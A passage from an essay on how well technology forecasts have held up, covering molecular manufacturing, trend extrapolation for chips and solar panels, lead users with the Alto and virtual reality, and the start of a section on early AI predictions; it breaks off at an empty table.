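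The best-known critic, Richard Smalley, had been an admirer. Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, read *Engines of Creation* in one sitting and gave the keynote talk at Foresight's 1997 conference. He told Pescovitz there, for the article *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, that an assembler's fingers would be too fat, because they would be made of atoms, and too sticky, because atoms would stay stuck to them. A reaction also depends on the movements of perhaps 20 atoms, each free to move in three directions, so something has to control up to 60 motions at once. In 1997 Smalley still thought that a catalyst or enzyme at the fingertip might solve the problem, but by 2003 he considered assemblers physically impossible.

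Drexler answered him in an exchange that Baum (2003) introduced in Chemical & Engineering News. He pointed out that ribosomes have no such fingers and that he had never proposed any. His machines would hold whole reactive molecules and bring them together in the right position. The atoms in each molecule would stay attached to their neighbours, so nothing else would need to hold them. Keeping the molecules apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions.

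Smalley replied that this amounted to an enzyme, and that enzymes work only in water, where nobody can make silicon crystals or steel. Drexler said his factory would use conveyors and positioning arms, not enzymes, and that if a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers would change the conditions or choose a different target. Smalley said he had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work.

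He was right that nobody had shown the list to be long, but he had not ruled out a long one. His argument about fingers refuted a design that Drexler had not proposed. Drexler recalled thinking at an earlier meeting that the real question was "Are there enough things that will?" Both men had arrived at the same question, which only experiments could answer.

In *Wired article on Drexler*, a post to the mailing list of a group of technological optimists called the Extropians, Finney (2004) wrote that Drexler had lost because the burden of proof was his. Placing the burden of proof on a technology's proponents is sensible when deciding whether to expect it soon, but their failure to demonstrate the technology is a poor reason to call it impossible, because it doesn't show that anything prevents the technology from working.

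Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* goes too far in the other direction when it says that nobody has suggested a flaw in Drexler's analysis. The chemist Julius Rebek had objected to his use of carbenes, a very reactive kind of carbon compound. A speaker in *NanoDebate* (2005) also pointed out that biological machines work on a different principle from mechanical ones, in surroundings where inertia hardly matters and random collisions constantly jostle every part. Cells therefore prove that some kind of molecular manufacturing is possible, but are much weaker evidence for rigid gears and conveyor belts.

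### Fifteen years, given the money

At a US Senate hearing in 1992, Al Gore asked Drexler what to expect by 2010 if molecular nanotechnology received the kind of support that biotechnology had received for a decade. Drexler said it was one of the hardest questions in the field. He could calculate the behaviour of molecular machinery but did not know how to calculate the progress of a research programme that still had a series of problems to solve. He then gave his usual answer: "fifteen years would not be surprising for major, large-scale applications".

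Drexler's first answer was better, because the figure of fifteen years could not have been derived from anything in *Nanosystems* and listeners had no way to check it. He had also given other answers. A review of *Engines of Creation* reported his estimate as under fifty years, and in a 1991 book he and his co-authors wrote "No one knows". *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026) cites "No one knows" as a sign that Drexler never offered a simple countdown. That is hard to reconcile with what he told the Senate.

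Other insiders, at a small advocacy group called the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, were bolder. In 2006 they defended their projection that molecular manufacturing was "likely by 2015, and almost certainly by 2020", according to IEET's *Predicting the Future*. Both dates have passed, and Ventura still describes the molecular factory as a long-term goal.

### What chemists could build by 2026

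Experimenters have nevertheless begun to answer Smalley's question. Much of the work comes from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose researchers include Freitas and Ralph Merkle, another long-standing member of Drexler's circle. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope images a surface by moving a sharp metal tip over it. The Ottawa group reverses this arrangement by standing tall molecules on a silicon surface and moving a flat-ended silicon chip above them. Each molecule acts both as a tip for imaging the chip and as a tool that reacts with it.

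In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) report using these tools to place pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites. They first removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip to create a reactive spot and stripped a protective iodine atom from the tool. Then they moved the chip towards the tool in tiny steps until a bond formed, and pulled the chip back with the carbon attached. This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. Their largest pattern, an X, contained 18 carbon atoms. They also extended some of the pairs into four-carbon chains, although the success rate fell to 84% when they built a second chain beside the first.

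In a companion study, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tested their tool on bare silicon without this preparation. It deposited carbon only about 54% of the time and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then designed a tool to remove silicon atoms deliberately, with slightly different legs and a carbon atom in place of the original's one germanium atom. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 recorded attempts.

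These results refute the strongest version of Smalley's case. He had told Drexler that any such system would need a liquid medium, but these reactions take place in a vacuum, with no enzyme. The results also partly support him, because pushing molecules together was not enough. Success also depended on careful preparation of the site and on the exact structure of the tool. There are now some reliable reactions, but very few.

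This work is still very far from a factory. At a 93% success rate, with no way to repair mistakes, the chance of placing 100 carbon pairs without an error is about one in a thousand. Drexler's design required a million operations a second, with errors as rare as those of a computer's switches. The Ottawa group works at four degrees above absolute zero and uses up a tool molecule with each placement. Automation may help with speed. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules.

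### Did the idea fail for lack of money?

Drexler's defenders say that hardly anyone funded research on molecular manufacturing. President Clinton proposed a National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and an early planning document described building large structures "atom by atom". *Works in Progress* reports that the programme, once running, redefined nanotechnology as work on anything roughly 1 to 100 nanometres across, which included fine powders and coatings. In *Dear Mr. President*, Drexler complained that short-term projects were taking resources from the core technology. Finney notes that Congress also dropped a proposal for molecular manufacturing research from a later funding bill. The Foresight Institute attributes Smalley's attacks to a fear that public alarm about dangerous nanomachines would threaten government funding.

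This explanation is at least partly right, and it affects how to judge the predictions. Twenty years of neglect are only weak evidence against feasibility, unlike twenty years of well-funded failure. Drexler's fifteen-year estimate also depended on funding that never came, so 2007 was not a fair test of it. But as with O'Neill, the lack of funding is a better defense of the engineering than of the forecast, because molecular manufacturing offered funders little they could use or inspect in the meantime.

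After visiting Japan, McKendree reported to Foresight that he kept hearing researchers would take nanotechnology seriously once somebody built one of the components Drexler had modelled. They had taken micromachines seriously only after seeing the first micromotor. McKendree thought this attitude was understandable but unwise. It seems wiser than he allowed, because a working component would have tested whether the designers understood the chemistry, which more modelling could not do.

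### Tools and products along the way

A feasibility calculation can show that a device breaks no known law of nature, if the inputs are right. This is a good answer to someone who calls the device impossible, as the rocket equation was to Campbell. But the calculation is almost no help in predicting when the device will be built unless the builders can also name the tools they will use, estimate what those tools cost and say who will fund the work until the final product exists.

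The physicists of 1940 needed only one material that was hard to make, and they had more than one way to try to make it. Wartime governments funded them without requiring useful results along the way. The rocket builders had decades of work ahead of them, but they could start with small rockets and sell better ones to armies. O'Neill's plan could not be developed in stages like this, because a partly built space colony would be of little use.

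Molecular manufacturing has useful intermediate products. Chemists now make artificial molecular motors, fold DNA into chosen shapes and use AI to design proteins, and this work attracts funding for reasons unrelated to Drexler's factory. It may therefore not lead to the factory, because a company that wants a better drug has no reason to develop a protein that builds diamond structures. Spaceflight had a working liquid-fuelled rocket by 1926, before most of the rocket societies existed. The nearest equivalent for Drexler's plan would be a molecular tool that can make another molecular tool, and the Ottawa group still has to make its tools by ordinary chemical synthesis.

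## Extending a measured trend: computer chips and solar panels

Drexler could not calculate a date for molecular manufacturing, partly because there was no industry whose progress he could measure. Once a technology is on sale, a forecaster can measure how fast it has improved and assume that the rate will continue, a method called trend extrapolation. Gordon Moore used it in 1965 to make one of the best-known correct predictions in computing. A generation later, engineers at Intel, which Moore had co-founded, used it and were wrong, predicting processors that no company has ever sold.

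### Fitting and extending the line

The forecaster first chooses a quantity with a stable unit, such as the price of a solar module (a finished panel) per watt of output in full sunlight. The forecaster then plots past values on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios. A price that falls by the same percentage every year forms a straight line, which the forecaster fits and extends. Finally, the forecaster estimates how wrong the extended line could be.

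Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use a general form of Moore's law:

p(t) = p₀ × e^(μt)

Here p₀ is the starting price, t is the number of years, and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative if the price is falling. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, and from 1980 the price fell by about 10% a year. Starting in 2013 with μ = −0.10, the forecast for 2026 is 0.82 × e^(−1.3), or about 22 cents in 2013 dollars.

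The typical error, measured in logarithms, is roughly

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the size of an ordinary year's surprise, τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks, and m is the number of past yearly changes behind it. The τ is there because surprises accumulate, and the τ²/m because a short record gives an unreliable slope. Technologies that improve at solar's rate have a K of about 0.1, and the solar record supplied 33 yearly changes. The typical error is therefore 0.10 after one year and 0.43 after 13. Two such errors in either direction mean multiplying or dividing the price by about 2.3, which gives a range of roughly 10 to 52 cents for 2026.

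In September 2026, modules cost $0.11 a watt in China and $0.30 in the United States (Fazal, *Solar Panel Prices 2026*). In 2013 dollars, those prices are about $0.08 and $0.21. The American price is almost exactly on the line, and the Chinese price is just below the range.

One success proves little, so Farmer and Lafond also tested the method on 53 technologies. For each past date, they fitted the line to the previous few years and compared the forecast with what followed. Over some 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, the errors grew about as fast as the theory predicted. But they had started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. They made that cut using the whole record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Because of this mild hindsight selection, the test is better evidence that improving technologies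 improve steadily than that any given technology will keep improving.

The other standard formula dates from 1936, when Theodore Wright proposed that cost depends on experience instead of time:

C = C₁ × X^(−b)

where X is everything produced so far, C₁ is the cost of the first unit and b sets how fast costs fall. Every doubling of X cuts the cost by the same percentage. Lam et al. (2018), in *A sunny future*, report that the world's solar capacity grew from 5.1 gigawatts in 2005 to 229 in 2015, which is about 5.5 doublings. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, a common estimate for solar modules, a module that cost $1 at the start should cost 0.8^5.5, or 29 cents, at the end.

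Moore's formula predicts a technology's price from the date alone. Wright's works only if the forecaster assumes how much people will produce, as *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) points out. The two forecasts are nearly the same while production grows exponentially, but when that growth slows, only Wright's predicts that costs will fall more slowly too. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six formulas on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). Wright's did best, though Farmer and Lafond describe it as roughly tied with Moore's. Ray Kurzweil's forecasts of computing power extend curves like Moore's, and the scaling laws of neural networks are power laws like Wright's.

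### Moore's five points

Moore ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor when he drew his line through only five data points, from 1959 to 1964 (Computer History Museum, *1965*). He plotted the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest. Adding components spread the cost of the chip and its package, but beyond some number too many chips came out faulty. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) put the cheapest number at 50, observed that it had been doubling every year, and predicted that it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

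The industry managed nine doublings in those ten years instead of ten, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*, so Moore's prediction was too high by a factor of about two. In 1975 he predicted that the pace would slow to a doubling every two years, and Intel's leading processors then kept very close to that pace until 2000. He was also right about the effects of the trend. His 1965 paper mentions home computers, automatic controls for cars and portable personal communications, seven years before Brand's article.

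The five points alone can't justify this success. Transistor costs have a K of 0.24, and with only four yearly changes as data, the error formula gives a ten-year range of about 17 times too high to 17 times too low. Moore's confidence in his trend line came from an engineering feasibility calculation that anyone in the industry could check. He calculated that manufacturers' existing precision was enough to fit 65,000 components into a quarter of a square inch. He argued that heat would not be an obstacle, and that raising the share of working chips required engineering effort but no new science.

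The industry later organised itself around the trend. Making a smaller transistor requires new lenses, chemicals, test equipment and design software at the same time, so the companies that supply them need to know when the others will be ready. Chip makers therefore published a shared roadmap with target sizes and dates. In *ITRS-2001 Overview*, Kahng (2002), who chaired the roadmap's design group, counted more than 800 contributors to the 2001 edition and thought the industry could not progress without such coordination. He listed "'Requirement' vs. 'Prediction'" among the roadmap's tensions. The roadmap used the term "red brick" for a requirement that nobody yet knew how to meet.

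Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy provoked Szilard to try to prove him wrong, whereas the roadmap gave hundreds of companies a reason to make its forecast come true. They often beat the forecast. The 1999 edition set a target of 130-nanometre features for 2002, and Semiconductor Digest reports that manufacturers got there a year early. But the roadmap can't fully explain Moore's trend, which was more than 25 years old when the first roadmap appeared.

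### The ten-gigahertz processor

A processor's clock speed, which sets the pace of its operations, is measured in gigahertz (GHz), or billions of ticks per second. Intel's forecasters had good reason to distrust cautious predictions of clock speed. In 1989 they had predicted that a processor in 2000 would have 50 million transistors and run at 0.25 GHz. The Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million transistors and ran at 1.5 GHz, according to AnandTech's *Facts from Intel*.

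Yu (1996), then Intel's head of microprocessor products, reviewed the earlier underestimates in *The Future of Microprocessors* and predicted a clock speed of 4 GHz for 2006. His colleagues soon predicted much higher speeds. Bekker (2000), in *Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race*, reported that Intel planned to reach 10 GHz within five to ten years. Gelsinger (2001), in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, predicted 20 to 30 GHz by 2010, and Intel (2001) promised almost as much by about 2007 in a press release.

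| Forecast | Target year | Clock speed | Transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu, 1996 | 2006 | 4 GHz | 350 million |
| Intel, December 2000 (Bekker) | 2005–2010 | 10 GHz | over 400 million |
| Gelsinger, February 2001 | 2010 | 20–30 GHz | 1 billion |
| Intel, June 2001 | about 2007 | nearly 20 GHz | 1 billion |
| Industry roadmap, 2001 (Kahng) | 2016 | 28.8 GHz | not given |

In October 2004, when its fastest chip ran at 3.6 GHz, Intel gave up on a 4 GHz Pentium, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Intel stops the clock race* (2004). Ordinary processors still run far below 10 GHz. The oldest forecast in the table came closest on clock speed. The transistor forecasts were much more accurate. In January 2007 Intel described new two-core processors with more than 400 million transistors and four-core processors with more than 800 million.

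Clock speeds stopped rising because of heat. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to its capacitance times the square of the voltage times the clock speed. In each generation, engineers shrank a transistor's length and width to about 0.7 of their previous values, which halved its area. If they also cut the voltage to 0.7 of its previous value, they could make the clock about 1.4 times faster while halving the power the transistor used. The chip would get no hotter, because it would use the same power per unit of area. Moore had pointed out this advantage of shrinking in 1965.

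By 2001 engineers could no longer cut the voltage as quickly, because a transistor that works at a lower voltage is harder to switch off completely and leaks current. Kahng's slides showed leakage in fast transistors rising a thousandfold by 2016. They also showed voltage falling to 0.85 of its previous value with each generation, instead of 0.7. By the same arithmetic, power per unit of area then rises by almost half with each generation and more than triples in three. Designers had also got about half of the recent gains in speed by having chips do less work between clock ticks, and that work was close to the practical minimum.

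Designers could use more transistors without raising the clock speed. They could add memory, which uses about a tenth of the power of logic, or several processor cores running in parallel.

Gelsinger himself calculated in his paper that continuing the trend would require absurd amounts of power. He wrote that "business as usual" would not work and recommended multiple cores, yet he still ended with the forecast of 20 to 30 GHz. That was somewhat below the trend, since doubling every two years from 1.5 GHz would have given 48 GHz by 2010. Kahng wrote in his slides that clock speed could not keep doubling with each generation, and the roadmap accordingly projected slower growth, but its forecast still reached 28.8 GHz. After years of forecasting too low, these engineers had probably come to expect some unforeseen invention to rescue the trend. An outsider who followed their reasoning and ignored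 their headline number would have made a better forecast.

### Solar forecasts that were too cautious

Forecasters of solar costs made the opposite mistake for much longer. Governments use large computer models of energy and the economy to plan climate policy. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections from nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. A system that cost $1 in 2010 would have cost 77 cents in 2020 at the average projected rate, but cost 20 cents at the actual rate.

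The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, also projected costs that were much too high, even in its scenarios with the strongest climate policies. A forecast published in 2010 that just applied Wright's law was far more accurate than any of these. Modellers call their outputs projections, not forecasts. Many of their models did include Wright's law, but the modellers also limited how fast solar could spread and set a floor on its cost. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for such floors, and actual costs repeatedly fell below them.

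Solar specialists were too cautious as well. Curtright, Morgan and Keith (2008), in *Expert Assessments of Future Photovoltaic Technologies*, asked 18 of them about future module prices. Only seven thought it more likely than not that any solar technology would reach $0.30 a watt by 2030, and only ten thought so for 2050. By September 2026, Chinese modules sold for about a third of that price.

Specialists close to the factories also made forecasts that now look too high. In 2016 Lam et al. questioned 16 specialists in China's solar industry, which made about 70% of the world's modules. Their best estimates for the cost of producing a standard module in 2030 averaged $0.27 a watt and ranged from $0.16 to $0.46. The 2026 price of $0.11 is already below the lowest estimate. The specialists were estimating costs rather than prices, and some of the gap may come from overcapacity, which can force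 manufacturers to sell below cost. But if costs were as high as the average estimate, manufacturers would be taking large losses on every module.

The same interviews suggest why experts underestimated how far costs would fall. Interviewees attributed past savings to dozens of changes, many of them at suppliers. Diamond wire cut 60 wafers from a kilogram of silicon, compared with 51 for steel wire. Silver per cell fell from 0.30 grams to 0.10 in five years. A factory that had needed about 2,000 workers could run with 400. Specialists can name only the improvements now under way, while a trend line also includes the effects of those that someone else will find in eight years' time.

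In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Jing Meng and colleagues checked experts' estimates and the forecasts of simple trend models for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. CMCC, a research centre involved in the study, reports in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the models' central forecasts were closer for five of the six. The models' ranges also contained the true cost much more often, partly because experts tend to give narrower ranges. But the models still forecast costs that were too high for five of the six technologies.

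The test covered only six related technologies over at most ten years, and Meng and colleagues warn against generalising from it. Much of the evidence for trend models also comes from a few researchers who work together. Doyne Farmer co-wrote four of the studies described here, and Rupert Way co-wrote two. Specialists have also sometimes been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. So an outsider can't correct for expert bias by always moving the estimate in one direction.

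*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes what may be a better way to use specialists' knowledge. Experts rate how complex a technology is and how much each installation has to be customised, and researchers convert the ratings into a rate of cost decline. In a check on wind and two kinds of solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of actual costs.

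### When to trust the line

The easiest thing to check about a trend is whether its record is long and regular. In 2001 Intel's transistor counts had followed the same line for 30 years, while clock speeds had been doubling every two years for only about a decade, after stalling in the mid-1980s. When the record is short, even the choice of model can change a forecast a great deal. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) shows this for electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water. Forecasts of their cost differ widely depending on whether experience in one country or with one design counts towards the others, even if every forecast assumes the same learning rate.

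In 2001, the length of the record would not have been enough to show whether the trend would continue, because a trend can fail however long it has lasted if its cause disappears. Forecasters also have to know why the quantity has been improving and check that the reason still holds. For clock speed, that meant checking whether voltage was still falling.

These trends also continue only if someone keeps paying for the production. The cost of an Intel chip factory rose from $200 million in 1986 to $2 billion a decade later, and the company could afford it because it sold about 60 million Pentium processors in 1995 instead of the three million it had expected. Solar manufacturers relied on subsidies in Europe and Japan, and on cheap loans and land from local governments in China. Under Wright's law, the same percentage drop in cost requires more production as an industry grows, because each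 doubling of cumulative output takes as much production as the industry's entire history up to that point.

Finally, the quantity has to be one that users care about. Buyers wanted faster programs, and clock speed was only one way to get them. Buyers of solar power want cheap electricity, and the price of a module is only part of its cost. The price of US solar module imports rose by more than 40%. Casey (2026) attributes the rise to new tariffs, which no one could have predicted from a learning curve. Installation matters even more. The Chinese specialists expected a complete solar system to cost $0.72 a watt in 2030, with the module accounting for only $0.27.

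## Using working prototypes early: networked personal computing and virtual reality

A cost curve can show roughly how cheap a component will become, but not what people will do with it. To find out early, a laboratory can build or buy, at great expense, a machine that most people will be able to afford ten or twenty years later. Its staff use the machine every day and learn what they still use it for once the novelty has gone. This method worked well for networked personal computers but has so far worked badly for virtual reality.

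### Lead users

The economist Eric von Hippel calls people in this position lead users. Urban and von Hippel (1988), in *Lead User Analyses for the Development of New Industrial Products*, define them as people who already have a need that most of the market will have months or years later, and who would gain a lot from meeting it. People who expect a large benefit will often build their own solution instead of waiting for one.

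Urban and von Hippel tested the idea on software for designing printed circuit boards. Expert engineers said that the important trend was towards packing components more densely, so the two researchers asked firms how dense their boards were and how they designed them. Of the 136 respondents, 23% worked for firms that had written their own software, and one firm had put more than 25 person-years into it. Suppliers had said that few customers would do this because it was so expensive and difficult. The researchers grouped the answers statistically and identified 38 lead users, who made denser boards than the other respondents, had adopted the software about seven years earlier and were less satisfied with what they could buy.

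Experts from five lead-user firms then designed a better system together, using only features that at least one of them already had working. Urban and von Hippel gave users a one-page description of it, along with similar descriptions of the best commercial system and of a program that one lead user had written for curved boards. The new design was the first choice of 79% of the users, and they preferred it to the best commercial system even at twice the price. The curved-board program was the first choice of 6.5%.

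These people rated a description rather than spending money, and the study didn't check whether ordinary users could have designed something just as popular. A more basic problem is that nobody can be sure who the lead users are until the market has followed them. Von Hippel had earlier found that users developed 82% of the scientific instruments he studied, but he studied only products that had reached the market. Plenty of people build things for themselves, and his book *Democratizing Innovation* reports that even in one broad class of consumer goods, 10% of users had developed or modified a product. The firm with the curved boards was ahead of the market in density and had built its own tool, yet hardly anyone else wanted it.

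### A thousand people on line

By 1968, about a thousand people at a few American research centres had spent several years using computers interactively. They sat at consoles connected to a large machine that divided its time among them (time-sharing). ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, provided much of the money. J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, who had each run ARPA's computing office, drew on this experience of interactive computing to predict in *The Computer as a Communication Device* (1968) that "in a few years" people would communicate better through a machine than face to face. They had just attended a meeting where participants called up one another's files on shared screens, and they thought it had done a week's work in two days.

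Licklider and Taylor also estimated that an hour on line would cost about $16, including $5 for processing and $3 for the telephone line. Someone who flew from Boston to Washington for the day paid roughly the same for each working hour there. Processing costs were halving every two years, so the $5 would fall to about 63 cents in six years. Transmission costs were falling much more slowly and would soon be the largest item. They called this the "strongest damper" on their hopes.

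They expected the first experimental networks to take at least two years. Working networks might reach critical size in as little as six years, "if everyone got onto ...". ARPA's network made its first connection a year after the paper, according to Gizmodo's *How We Imagined the Internet Before the Internet Even Existed*, and it was already in regular use when Brand described it in 1972. The short-term forecast was good. Ordinary households didn't go online in large numbers until the mid-1990s, about two decades after the earliest date they gave for networks reaching critical size.

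Licklider and Taylor were right that messages between computers would replace most letters and that people would form communities around shared interests instead of location. They also imagined a program that would learn its owner's habits and friendships and handle minor matters, and companies have only recently begun to sell useful versions of this. They were wrong that business trips would become rare, and very wrong that unemployment would disappear because everyone would be needed to debug software. The founders of Google and Facebook, who profited from the shift to networked computing, had not been born when the paper came out.

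Licklider and Taylor also wrongly thought that such systems could be developed only on large shared computers. Taylor then moved to Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where his colleagues showed that they could be developed on small ones.

### The Alto and the computer clubs

In December 1972 the PARC researcher Butler Lampson proposed building 10 to 30 copies of a new personal computer, the Alto. Alan Kay wanted 15 to 20 of them as "interim Dynabooks" for his research on education, but Lampson argued in *Why Alto* (1972) that they would have many other uses. The first one cost Xerox $12,000, and a commercial version might have sold for $40,000, according to the Computer History Museum's *Alto I CPU with monitor, mouse, keyboard and 5-key chording keyset*.

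Lampson recalls in *Personal Distributed Computing* that even in 1975 people found it hard to believe that one person needed a whole computer. Sharing seemed sensible because computers were so much faster than people. But time-sharing users had already noticed how much they depended on a quick response, which a personal computer provides more reliably. Licklider and Taylor had learned from daily use what people would want, but not which machine would provide it.

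A computer that cost $40,000 in 1973 would have cost $2,500 in 1981 if its price had halved every two years. Apple's Macintosh, a simpler machine with a similar screen and mouse, went on sale in 1984 for $2,495. The comparison is rough, because screens and cases don't get cheaper as fast as chips, but it shows how PARC, by paying more, gained experience with this kind of computer about ten years early. Apple and Microsoft still earned far more from personal computers than Xerox did.

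Hobbyists worked on the same technology with much cheaper machines. In March 1975, soon after a small company began selling the Altair, a computer kit that cost about $400, some of them started the Homebrew Computer Club in a garage a few miles from PARC. The Altair came without a screen or keyboard and did almost nothing useful, but the club's members could afford it, whereas hardly anyone could afford PARC's better computer. The hobbyists were better placed to make money, because they could sell each improvement to one another at once. One member, Steve Wozniak, designed the first Apple computers, and Bill Gates and Paul Allen started Microsoft with a programming language for the Altair. Still, anyone who expected a computer in every home soon was decades too early, since even half of American households didn't own one until about 2000.

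### Branwen's argument about timing

In the 1980s Brand visited the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, another group that was trying to live in the future, and published a book about it in 1988. The independent writer Gwern Branwen reread the book about three decades later and, in *Timing Technology*, called the lab's expectations "remarkably accurate". They included fast home connections and pocket-sized computers, which became ordinary in the 1990s and 2000s. The start-up General Magic had almost the same vision, of small networked devices with touchscreens. Its first product went on sale in 1994, thirteen years before the iPhone, and failed. Apple and Google later made most of the money from smartphones.

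Branwen noticed how few future millionaires appear in Brand's book, and concluded that correct foresight is largely useless to those who act on it. A new product usually needs several things to be ready at once, and nobody knows exactly when the last of them will be. The investor Eric Jackson expected smartphones to take off in mid-2004 and was "disappointed over and over again" until they did. Entrepreneurs who start too early run out of money, and those who wait for proof find that someone luckier already has the market. Pets.com went bust even though its backers were right that Americans would buy pet food online.

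Investors can't easily avoid the problem by investing in a whole technology. The United States had 272 car companies in 1909. Three companies came to dominate the industry, and two of those later went bankrupt. Researchers are also little help with timing, because few will admit that it is too early to work in their own field. Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset company Oculus, said that no virtual-reality researcher wants to publish the conclusion that "we should just not have a job for 20 years".

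The argument is convincing about how hard timing is, but "useless" is too strong. Several people from these groups got rich. Robert Metcalfe, who co-invented the network that connected the Altos, left PARC and co-founded 3Com to sell it. John Warnock and Charles Geschke left to found Adobe, whose first big product told printers how to draw a page. They didn't have to wait for all of PARC's vision to become affordable, because they sold parts of it that were ready. Some of General Magic's employees got a second chance. Tony Fadell went on to work on the iPhone, and Andy Rubin co-founded Android, which Google bought.

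These successes and the failures Branwen cites are hand-picked, and the judgment of the Media Lab is one reader's impression. But the examples suggest that being right helped people who could sell a working part or survive a first failure, and did little for a company that depended entirely on one launch date.

Branwen also thinks foresight is useful to society as a whole. A public agency such as ARPA can fund many projects and return to failed ideas when the missing parts become cheaper, without needing to own the winning company. A government that only wants to know what to prepare for doesn't need to own it either, and can learn a good deal from a group that is right about a technology but ten years early, even if that group's investors lose everything.

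### Virtual reality

Branwen cited virtual reality as another idea that was right but early, and whose time was finally coming. Engineers had imagined it by the 1950s and had a digital prototype by 1968. In the 1980s Jaron Lanier's company VPL made headsets and gloves that let people see and handle a simulated world. Nintendo's Power Glove used a version of VPL's design. Scott Fisher, another pioneer, moved to Japan because its government was building large research complexes for the technology. Nintendo released a headset, the Virtual Boy, in 1995 and discontinued it within a year.

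Lanier later said that "we just could never, never, never get it quite there", and blamed the cost of sensors, displays and batteries. That was a reasonable explanation until smartphone manufacturers made such parts cheap. Luckey estimated that someone could have built the Oculus headset for about $500 by mid-2008 if anyone had been paying attention. In 2014 he sold Oculus to Facebook, now Meta, for $2.3 billion. Facebook was confident that a mass market would develop, so he profited without waiting for one.

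Meta has since sold headsets for a few hundred dollars and has spent far more on the technology than earlier backers could. Yet Omdia's *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in 1H26* (2026) puts worldwide shipments of headsets and lighter glasses with built-in displays at 1.9 million in the first half of 2026. In June, Omdia had forecast 6.2 million for the year, according to Advanced Television's *Forecast* (2026), so manufacturers would have to ship 4.3 million in the second half to meet that forecast.

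Analysts define this market differently, but they agree that shipments of virtual-reality headsets are falling. IDC's *Augmented and Virtual Reality Headsets Market Insights* (2026) reports that the whole market grew by 5% in the second quarter compared with a year earlier, but shipments of virtual-reality headsets fell by 38% and those of mixed-reality headsets, which also show the wearer's surroundings, fell by 22%. Counterpoint Research's *Global XR (AR & VR Headsets) Market Share* (2026) partly attributes the decline to a price rise that Meta made when memory chips became expensive. The effect of that price rise may be temporary, but shipments had already fallen by 17% in the first quarter, which Counterpoint attributed to a lack of new products and other stimulus.

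Reality Labs, the Meta division that makes the headsets, had lost nearly $88 billion by mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026). In the third quarter it lost another $4.13 billion on revenue of $443 million, or about nine dollars for every dollar of sales. The division also makes smart glasses, so not all of the loss comes from virtual reality. Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026) reports that Meta will now release new virtual-reality devices only when it has "major breakthroughs". Its next device, due in spring 2027, will cost $1,300.

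### When early users resemble later buyers

PARC's researchers and virtual reality enthusiasts both had working machines and were convinced of their promise. Urban and von Hippel suggest ways to judge which groups are right before the market outcome is known. Lead users are a good guide if ordinary users judge the product by the same standards and like it more the more they know about the field. If some people are enthusiastic and others indifferent, lead users are a poor guide, because the product may suit only a small part of the market.

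The Alto does well on these tests. Its users were computer scientists, but they spent much of their time writing, filing and sending messages, as office workers did. Its price was the main thing keeping it out of ordinary offices, and falling chip costs were bringing that price down.

Counterpoint finds that demand for virtual reality has held up better among companies and governments than among consumers. A headset lets an organisation rehearse a dangerous job or walk through an unbuilt factory in a way that a screen can't. For most people at home, a screen is good enough, and a lower price doesn't change the need to wear the headset and shut out the room. The organisations that need headsets may be like the firm with the curved boards, whose need was real but unusual.

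Another useful check is whether demand grows as the price falls. Personal computers found more buyers as they became cheaper and better. Virtual reality headsets have improved enormously and dropped from laboratory prices to a few hundred dollars, yet shipments are now shrinking. "Too early" was a good explanation for the failures of the 1990s, when the parts cost too much, but it is a weaker explanation today.

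The forecast for virtual reality could still turn out to be correct. Videophones flopped after their appearance at the 1964 World's Fair, and people explained that nobody wanted to put on make-up to answer a call. In 2012 Branwen watched an aunt chat by video with her daughter half a continent away, and decided that the old videophones had not been good enough. Virtual reality may need a similar improvement, perhaps in weight or comfort. Its supporters would make a stronger case if they said in advance how light, cheap and comfortable a headset must be before poor sales would count against their forecast.

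## Generalising from early demonstrations: AI from 1957 to 1992 and self-driving cars

The Alto was a good preview of later office computers. The first artificial intelligence (AI) programs were a poorer preview of what followed, because their builders had picked tasks that a 1950s computer could manage. A program that proves simple theorems, or a car that completes a chosen route, is a real achievement, but it is a mistake to assume that the rest of the job is more of the same work.

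### Four predictions for 1967

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon told a banquet audience of operations researchers, who apply mathematics to planning, that the world already had machines that think, learn and create. The speech, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), made four predictions, each meant to come true within ten years.

| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
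|---|---|
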